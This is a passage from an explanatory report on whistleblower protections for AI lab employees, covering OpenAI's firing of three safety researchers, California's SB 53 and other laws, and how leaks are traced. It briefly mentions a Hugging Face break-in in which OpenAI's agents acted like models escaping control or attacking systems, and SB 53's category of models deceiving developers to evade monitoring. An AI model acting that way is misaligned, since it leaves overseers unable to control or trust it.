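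OpenAI's response was less specific than the recommendations. The researchers wanted the company to stop developments that make models harder to monitor. OpenAI said it agreed with the "ethos" of preserving monitorability and was investing significant resources in it. A company could do both and still release a model like Astra, if it decided that the gain in performance was worth the loss of monitorability.

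The third recommendation matters most to OpenAI employees who still work with evaluators. If the company believes its policies on outside contacts are clear, it could publish them without revealing any secrets. They would need to say who may speak to an evaluator, about what and through which channels, and whom to ask when in doubt. An employee in Korbak's position could then check before answering a question. Otherwise, she has to guess what Korbak did wrong, and the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

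### The letter from twenty House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had been pressing OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack since 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and his office noted in a follow-up letter that the company had pointed to material it had already made public, including a conference talk, a blog post and the work of METR and Redwood. Casar also wrote to Anthropic about security incidents there. He told both companies that their unwillingness to provide the requested information was "deeply concerning", according to a press release from his office, and asked them to reply by 15 September.

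On 29 October Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. They asked him to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

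The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. They seem to accept that the researchers shared something, and object to the punishment. The researchers, however, say that they did their jobs and disclosed nothing confidential. That defence would fail if OpenAI proved that one of them had described Astra's design to Greenblatt, but the lawmakers could still argue that the researcher was right to do so.

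The letter also covered OpenAI's wider safety problems. The company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring systems, tested on a replay of the Hugging Face incident, had raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood.

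The twenty members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI were acting on their own and couldn't force it to answer. By early December, no reply from the company had appeared in the press.

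## Which disclosures by AI lab employees does the law protect?

US law mainly protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, or to someone inside the company who can act on the report. Since January 2026, California has also protected some lab employees who report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. None of the US rules below protects an employee who takes a safety concern to a private evaluator such as METR, or to a journalist. European law sometimes protects people who go public, but mainly those who work in Europe.

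| Rule | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate or correct the problem | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Anyone, including contractors | Suspected violations of law, even if the report reveals a trade secret | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Defence against trade-secret claims |
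| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible securities violations | SEC staff | SEC penalties against the company |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Suspected violations, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
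| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Set by each country, with a presumption of retaliation |

### Suspected lawbreaking in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so many of their employees can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. In June 2025, before California passed its AI law, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) called this statute the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

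The law protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, even if she is wrong about the law. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, a December 2025 decision by a California appeal court, a worker had accused his employer of breaking the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. He was mistaken, because that Act covers only pay gaps based on gender, race or ethnicity. According to Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, he needed only a reasonable belief that his employer had broken the law.

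The statute applies whether or not reporting the problem is part of the employee's job, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026). So a lab that pays safety researchers to find problems can't argue that their warnings were routine work rather than disclosures.

Section 1102.5 also applies when an employer punishes someone because it believes she has gone to the authorities or may do so. Suppose a leak investigation wrongly identifies an engineer as the person who reported a crime to the attorney general. The lab can't legally fire her for that, even though she made no report. But if the investigation wrongly identifies her as a newspaper's source, the section doesn't protect her, because it wouldn't have protected the real source either.

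Under the version in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), the section does not apply when an employer acts against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade-secret information. Contractors can't use the section, although labs often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations.

### Giving trade secrets to the authorities

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives a person immunity from trade-secret claims and prosecutions if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal.

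Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the person who signed the agreement in a federal trade-secret case.

The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing the employee. It depends on a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. It also doesn't excuse someone who broke into a system to get the material.

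An engineer who sends the attorney general a description of a secret training method might therefore defeat a trade-secret lawsuit and still lose her job. The exception in section 1102.5, read literally, could apply even to a confidential report to the government. She could argue that a disclosure permitted by federal law doesn't violate confidentiality. She would be safer asking a lawyer first, which the federal immunity allows, and leaving out design details the agency doesn't need.

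### The securities complaint against OpenAI

Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the US financial regulator, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The rule exists to protect investors, but it can also apply to safety concerns, because a lab that misdescribes its safety tests while raising money may be deceiving the people who buy its shares.

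In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that these agreements:

- forbade disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- required employees to keep the terms of the agreements secret;
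- made employees give up the financial awards that whistleblowers can earn.

Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in these awards to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. If a company makes employees waive the awards, they can still report, but they lose a strong reason to take the risk.

The allegation about awards has the clearest support, because OpenAI's leaked exit release contained a waiver of awards. In September 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over a similar term in separation agreements, which let employees file complaints but made them waive any award. The allegation about consent fits the exit release less well, because the release let people give information to government agencies. The other agreements may have been stricter.

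OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. No SEC penalty or finding against the company over the complaint is publicly known.

### Catastrophic risks under SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, added protection for some reports of dangers that don't involve a violation of law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

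In January 2026 OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI was the only large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Models have grown since, so the law probably covers more companies now. But if a company doesn't publish how much computing power it uses, its employees will find it hard to tell whether the law covers it.

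The new protection is for covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
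- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this covers. The institute points out that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer outside the safety team can't be sure the law protects her.

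A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
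- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The institute objects to several parts of this definition. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and so might a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however large. And because AI risks are new and uncertain, few people can predict whether an accident would cause $900 million in damage or $1.1 billion. An employee doesn't have to prove the figure, since the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But if she doubts that her belief would count as reasonable, she may keep quiet.

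In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents acted in ways that resemble two of the three kinds of conduct, but the known harm was far below the threshold. An employee who had warned the government in advance would have had to argue that the same weakness could cause a much larger disaster. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected such a warning.

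### Broken safety promises as lawbreaking

SB 53 may also help more employees by making some safety failures illegal. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. No frontier developer may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

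Under section 1102.5, any employee can report a breach of these duties. She doesn't have to be a covered employee or show that 50 people might die.

Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold described a hypothetical company that discovers in testing that its new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that employees think are easy to circumvent, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse. Damage of that size would still fall short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. But if the company's statements misrepresented a catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, an employee could now report them as a suspected violation.

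As with Anthropic's internal reporting channel, what an employee can report depends on what her company has promised. Skipping a safety test violates this part of SB 53 only if the company's framework requires the test.

### Reporting channels and remedies in SB 53

A large frontier developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53. It must send anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused of wrongdoing don't receive the reports about them. Under its policy, OpenAI commits to reply to a concern about a dangerous model only when the review is over, but the law entitles a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to monthly updates during the investigation.

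The law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person behind an anonymous report. The institute also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause as well. If she is sincere but her reasons are weak, she may have no claim if the company identifies her and retaliates.

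Developers may not make contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. If a company retaliates, an employee can ask a court for a temporary order, such as one restoring her job while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

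A company can be fined $1 million for breaking one of SB 53's transparency rules, but only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The institute thinks the smaller fine won't deter a company with $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit for damages might. An employee with several million dollars in equity could claim far more than the fine.

It is also unclear what the authorities would do with a report. The attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them every year, which should show whether employees use the law.

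The final law was weaker than earlier drafts. Late amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also removed a reference to third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, indicated to the San Francisco Public Press in November 2025 that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

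### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's general statute. Section 740 covers independent contractors and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. The institute notes that such a danger can include significant harm to one person.

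An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. One exception is when she reasonably fears that a supervisor would destroy evidence. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, she will also be able to report a breach of it as a violation of law.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. A European employee who believes her lab has neglected one of these duties can therefore report this as a suspected breach of law.

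The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. The tool offered confidentiality from the start, but protection from retaliation under the AI Act began only in August 2026.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Article 15 also protects an employee who goes public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

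A researcher in San Francisco could send a report through the AI Office's tool. But if her American employer then fired her, she would probably struggle to persuade a court to apply European employment protections to a job in California. A colleague doing the same work in the lab's Paris or Dublin office would be in a much stronger position.

### The bills in Congress

By late August 2026, Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Three Republican and three Democratic senators joined him, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the must-pass annual defence bill. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

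Grassley's bill would protect reports about a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's requirement of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and federal employees have worked under it for decades. The bill would also cover security weaknesses that could let foreign states steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, which Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about in a 2023 memo.

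Employees could report to the government or inside the company. If a company retaliated, they could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue in federal court, with remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies couldn't use contracts to make people waive these rights or agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. The version in the defence bill would also cover contractors.

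The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold think it probably wouldn't cover highly speculative fears about the future either. They consider these limits sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

Congress is also considering three bills to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills and mentions no whistleblower protection in any of them. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), which covers the original FRONTIER bill of July, lists audits and incident reports but no protection for employees. Both are short summaries, so they may have left out protections that the bills contain.

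Even without such a clause, these bills could widen what employees may safely report. Each would create new federal duties for AI companies, and a California employee who suspected her company of breaching one could report it under section 1102.5. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections would remain.

The SAFE AI bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so an employee who told one of them about a suspected violation would be speaking to a government official. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, independent organisations would do the checking, and an employee who spoke to them might have no more protection than she has when speaking to METR today. Most of the SAFE AI bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

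### Five disclosures

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer, assessing whether its models could cause a disaster. This makes her a covered employee under SB 53. The table shows how Californian and federal law would treat her in three situations. In the first, the company has skipped a safety test that its published framework requires. In the second, it has followed every rule, but she reasonably believes the new model could act on its own to disable hospital systems and kill hundreds of people. In the third, it has followed every rule, and she expects a cyberattack that would cost $40 million and hurt nobody.

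| Whom she tells | Company skipped a required test | Legal, but could kill hundreds | Legal, and could cost $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| The board | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
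| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

She would be protected if she told her manager, because a manager has authority over her. She would also be protected if she told a colleague whose job includes investigating or correcting the problem. If the company has broken no law, that colleague must be a covered employee too. Telling a friend on another team who has no such responsibility would not be protected.

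**The board.** Neither California statute explicitly mentions boards, but a board can overrule and dismiss a company's executives, so its members very probably count as people with authority over an employee. She would still be protected if she bypassed her manager, because neither statute requires her to follow a chain of command.

When Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board about weak security in 2023, he might have struggled to show that his memo reported a violation, because that wasn't obviously illegal. Under SB 53, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights. An employee who told the board today that the company was ignoring those measures would be reporting a suspected breach of the law.

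California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline, and both statutes protect employees who use it. Hotline staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Before giving their names, callers may want to ask what happens to that confidentiality after the review. If the company has broken a law, employees can also report it to other government agencies, including the Office of Emergency Services.

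She has fewer options when the danger is catastrophic but legal. SB 53 then protects reports to California's attorney general or a federal authority, but not to the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general of another state. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. So a letter to Representative Greg Casar, who has been pressing OpenAI about its safety incidents, might not be protected.

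The law also protects employees who give information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation. Nolan reports that in autumn 2026 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, around the time California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

**An outside evaluator.** None of the US statutes above lists a private safety organisation such as METR as a recipient. If a company authorises an employee to talk to METR, she doesn't break her confidentiality agreement by doing so, but these laws don't stop the company from firing her for it. She would have more protection if she took the same facts to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests AI models, because it is part of the US Commerce Department.

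After the autumn 2026 firings, Charlie Bullock also interpreted California law as protecting reports to the government or inside the company, but not those to "private third parties or the press". He added that this didn't make the firings acceptable, and withheld judgement on them because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

Bullock's reading matches the text of both California statutes, and the gap he describes is likely to affect more people soon. In a September 2026 White House accord, AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. More employees will then have to answer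 auditors' questions as part of their jobs, without legal protection if the company dislikes the answers.

If the employee told a journalist, the company could fire her, and could sue her if she revealed confidential information. The immunity for disclosing trade secrets wouldn't apply, since a reporter is neither a government official nor a lawyer. Federal labour law gives most employees some freedom to talk publicly about pay and working conditions, but that doesn't cover a model's ability to attack hospitals.

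An employee who reports to the attorney general and later gives an interview would keep her protection for the report, but the company could fire her for the interview. It would have to be prepared to prove in court that the interview was the real reason.

Some of these answers would be different if she worked elsewhere. In New York, the law might protect her for telling her manager about the $40 million attack if she could show a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Paris, it might protect her even for talking to a journalist, if she had already reported a breach of the AI Act to an authority and the authority had failed to act.

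### How a court decides why someone was fired

A company that fires a whistleblower nearly always gives another reason. For many years, US courts dealt with this through a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. The employee first offers basic evidence that she made a protected report, that the employer punished her, and that the two were linked. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for its decision. Finally, the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning it hides the real one.

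The last step is hard for employees because a company can often point to a genuine fault, and most of the evidence about its motives is in its own files.

California's Supreme Court rejected this test for section 1102.5 cases in January 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger 2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold PPG's paint in home improvement stores, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He refused, and complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later it fired Lawson, who had been missing his sales targets.

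A federal trial judge ruled for PPG because Lawson hadn't produced enough evidence that his poor performance was a pretext. California's Supreme Court held that the judge had used the wrong test. Since 2003, another part of the Labor Code, section 1102.6, has set out two steps:

1. The employee must prove that her protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. She has to show only that this is more likely than not.
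2. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a considerably higher standard of proof.

The difference matters most when a company has more than one motive for firing someone. Suppose a researcher tells the attorney general in March that her lab lied about a safety test. In April the lab discovers that she sent work files to her personal email account, which its rules forbid, and fires her. Under the older test, she would have to prove that the violation was a pretext, and she might lose because she did break the rule. Under section 1102.6, she can admit that the violation played a part, as long as she shows that her report contributed too.

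The lab would then have to show that it would have fired her over the emails alone. Its strongest evidence would be records showing that it had fired other employees for the same thing. If it had only warned those employees, it would probably lose. The timing of the decision and any messages in which managers discussed her report would also matter. SB 53 uses the same two steps for covered employees who report catastrophic risks.

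Aschenbrenner's account of his firing fits this pattern, since he says OpenAI held both the document he shared and his earlier memo to the board against him. If a court believed him, the memo would count as a contributing factor, but he would still have to show that it was a protected report, which would have been hard in 2023.

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 would face a similar obstacle. Under California's test, Mikita Balesni would need to identify a protected report, such as a warning to executives that losing the ability to monitor models created a catastrophic risk, and show that it contributed to his dismissal. He wouldn't have to prove his claim that the firings were pretextual. His contacts with outside safety organisations wouldn't count as protected reports, even if OpenAI fired him for them. Based on what was known in early October, Nolan thinks the three probably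 wouldn't qualify for whistleblower protection.

If SB 53 covers an employee, she can ask a court for a temporary order to get her job back quickly. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the whistleblower rules. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim, so the two sides may argue about its stated reason at that early stage.

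## How are leaks traced, and does the threat silence safety concerns?

A company looking for a leaker usually starts with records of who opened the leaked document. It then narrows the list of suspects by comparing texts, interviewing people and checking devices. These methods rarely identify one person with certainty, and they put innocent people under suspicion. Research on other workplaces suggests that fear of retaliation and restrictive contracts keep some employees quiet, but nobody has measured how large the effect is at AI labs. Many lab employees spoke out in 2026, though most of what they said in public revealed nothing confidential.

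### How a company looks for the source

Most large companies store their work on systems that log who opened, downloaded or forwarded each file. When a document appears in the press, the security team can use the log to make an initial list of suspects. The list includes everyone who opened the file for ordinary reasons, and it misses anyone who saw it on a colleague's screen or heard about it from someone else.

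The team can also compare the published text with internal versions. If a newspaper prints a figure that appears only in an early draft, its source probably had that draft. Some employers give each person a slightly different copy in advance. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that his car company Tesla once caught a leaker by sending seemingly identical emails, each with a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences. Eleven gaps allow 2,048 patterns, enough to give each of 2,000 employees a unique copy. The method fails if the journalist paraphrases the email.

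Investigators can learn things from interviews that logs don't record, such as why someone opened a file from another team's project. But a person who has forgotten a six-month-old email may seem to be hiding it. A company can also generally search the laptops it owns, but it normally needs the owner's consent to search a personal phone. OpenAI sought that consent from three researchers in September 2026. A phone may show only that two people were in contact, not what they told each other.

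### OpenAI's reported leak-hunting ChatGPT

OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to help trace leaks. Palazzolo reported this for The Information in February 2026, in *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, citing one unnamed source. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team feeds published articles about OpenAI's internal affairs into the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them.

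The report is plausible but unconfirmed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently described an internal AI agent that could do this job, since it answers questions in ordinary language and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and no public evidence connects the tool to the firings of autumn 2026.

A human investigator could do the same search, but much more slowly. A company will probably investigate only serious leaks if each search takes days, but it can check every article about itself if a search takes minutes. A language model can also match ideas rather than exact words, so paraphrasing protects a source less than it used to. A tool that searches everyone's messages will also find those in which employees discuss whether to raise a safety concern, which may make them less willing to discuss it in writing.

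### Leak firings at other labs

Meta carried out the largest known round of leak firings at a company that builds frontier AI. In February 2025 it told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. A spokesman said that leaking broke the rules "no matter the intent". The firings followed a series of press stories about internal meetings, and there is no sign that they were related to AI safety. But a rule that ignores intent would apply equally to an employee who leaked information to expose a danger.

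In the best-known cases at Google and xAI, the employees spoke under their own names, so the companies did not have to trace a leak. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in July 2022, after he told The Washington Post that Google's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and published a transcript of his conversations with it. Google said he had broken its data security policies. Few experts shared his view of LaMDA, but he appears to have held it sincerely.

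Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, resigned in February 2025 over a post on X that ranked leading AI models, including the company's unreleased Grok 3. By his account, xAI said the post revealed confidential information and told him to delete it or lose his job. He said the supposed secret was that Grok 3 existed, which Musk had already mentioned in public.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly fired anyone for leaking.

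### How many suspects are innocent?

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and two of its internal documents reach the same newspaper. The logs show that 100 people, or 5% of the staff, opened each one. If people who opened the first document were no more likely than anyone else to open the second, about five people would have opened both. If one person leaked both documents, at least four of those five suspects are innocent.

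A third leak would probably clear the four innocent suspects. If 100 people opened the third document too, each innocent suspect has a 5% chance of being among them, so there is an 81% chance that all four drop off the list. Someone who leaks repeatedly is therefore much easier to find than someone who leaks once.

In practice, people on the same project read the same documents, so the overlap might be 60 people rather than five, and further leaks from that project would hardly shorten the list. The calculation also assumes only one leaker. If two people leaked one document each, all five people who read both could be innocent.

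An investigator with several suspects left will look for something that sets one of them apart, such as contact with outsiders or a recent quarrel with management. Safety researchers are particularly at risk of being singled out this way. If half of a lab's safety staff regularly talk to outside experts, about two of four innocent suspects on that staff will do so too, so such contact is weak evidence of leaking. Open critics of the company seem to have a motive, but a careful leaker might well avoid criticising it in meetings.

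Now suppose the leaked document is a test report that the company shares only with a cleared team of 12. Any leak leaves 12 suspects before anyone has looked at a log or a phone. Comparing several leaks doesn't narrow the list, because all 12 read the same reports. But their manager knows them well, and if three of them objected to the test at the last meeting, he will probably suspect those three.

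Employees who use an anonymous hotline face the same problem, even though they are not leaking. The hotline can hide an employee's name, but the details of her complaint may still identify her. If she cites a result that only her 12-person team has seen, rather than a policy that all 2,000 employees have read, the complaint can be traced to that team, and a manager who has heard her raise the point before may recognise her at once.

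Labs have good security reasons to restrict dangerous findings to small teams, but this means the people who know most about a danger have the least anonymity when they report it. A team member can leave out the detail that would identify her, but her report will then be less convincing. She can persuade several colleagues to report the problem with her, so that no one person stands out, but first she has to tell them what she is planning. Or she can go to a government office that keeps her name confidential, though the company may still guess who she is once officials start asking about the finding.

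### Evidence from other workplaces

Employees seem to report more when being fired would hurt them less financially. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), using changes in unemployment benefits across US states. Higher benefits soften the loss of a job but don't change workplace hazards. They found that when a state raised its benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator.

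The principle probably holds at AI labs, but we can learn little about them from the size of the effect. California pays unemployed workers at most $450 a week, which hardly matters to a researcher with a million dollars in equity. She has far more to lose than most of the workers in the study, but she may also find another job within weeks. A factory worker can complain to a regulator that can inspect the site and order repairs, but someone worried about an AI model often has no such regulator, so she may see little point in taking even a small risk.

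In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to conceal unlawful conduct such as harassment. The economists compared reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously, before and after the laws and across states. Where the laws took effect, reviews became more negative and mentioned harassment more often, so the old agreements had apparently kept people quiet even when they could post anonymously.

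OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, which makes this study more relevant to them than most. But the laws covered how companies treat their staff, not technical secrets. Under a similar law, a lab could still forbid a researcher to publish or discuss an alarming test result. The law might help her describe how her manager reacted when she raised the concern, if that reaction was illegal.

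A contract can also affect people's behavior when no court would enforce it. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 people in the US labour force about noncompete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor. Some states, including California, don't enforce these agreements. Even in those states, employees who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, and they often gave the agreement as a reason for turning down an offer. People who thought their employer was likely to sue were more likely to turn down an offer because of the agreement.

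This is close to the position of the OpenAI employees who signed a promise of silence that may never have been binding. The comparison is imperfect, because changing jobs differs from warning the public, and people who sign noncompetes may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't measure. Lab employees can also afford better legal advice than most workers, though OpenAI's seven-day deadline left its employees little time to get it.

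None of these researchers studied leak investigations or AI companies. The closest thing to a survey of lab staff is AIWI's set of interviews and anonymous responses, but the number of participants is unknown, so it can't show how common fear of retaliation is.

### What people at OpenAI have said about fear

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 say their dismissal has frightened others. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work as they had before. They argued that if normal conduct can suddenly become a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In a post that NPR quotes, Jasmine Wang told OpenAI staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

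OpenAI rejects this. The research leader who wrote to staff about the firings said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." That assurance may not help much, because an employee can believe it and still worry that the company will treat her next conversation with an evaluator as a breach of the rules.

The three researchers wrote within about ten days of losing their jobs and had an obvious interest in showing that the firings did wider harm. But they had worked closely with the people they described, and Wang said she was hearing what the company was telling staff about her. Their account is reasonable evidence that some colleagues were afraid that week, though it can't show how many were or whether the fear lasted.

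Daniel Kokotajlo described a different kind of pressure to Fortune (2024), a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If he was right, the company could prevent research from being published without threatening anyone, by not approving a paper. Researchers might then stop proposing papers they expected the company to block.

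### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

By the three researchers' count, 394 people at OpenAI signed the July 2026 petition. The company had roughly 4,500 employees that month, according to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, so about 9% of the staff signed. At first, this looks like strong evidence that lab employees are not afraid.

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) took less courage than one might infer from these numbers. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. It criticises no company and reveals no secrets. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,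 and OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety.

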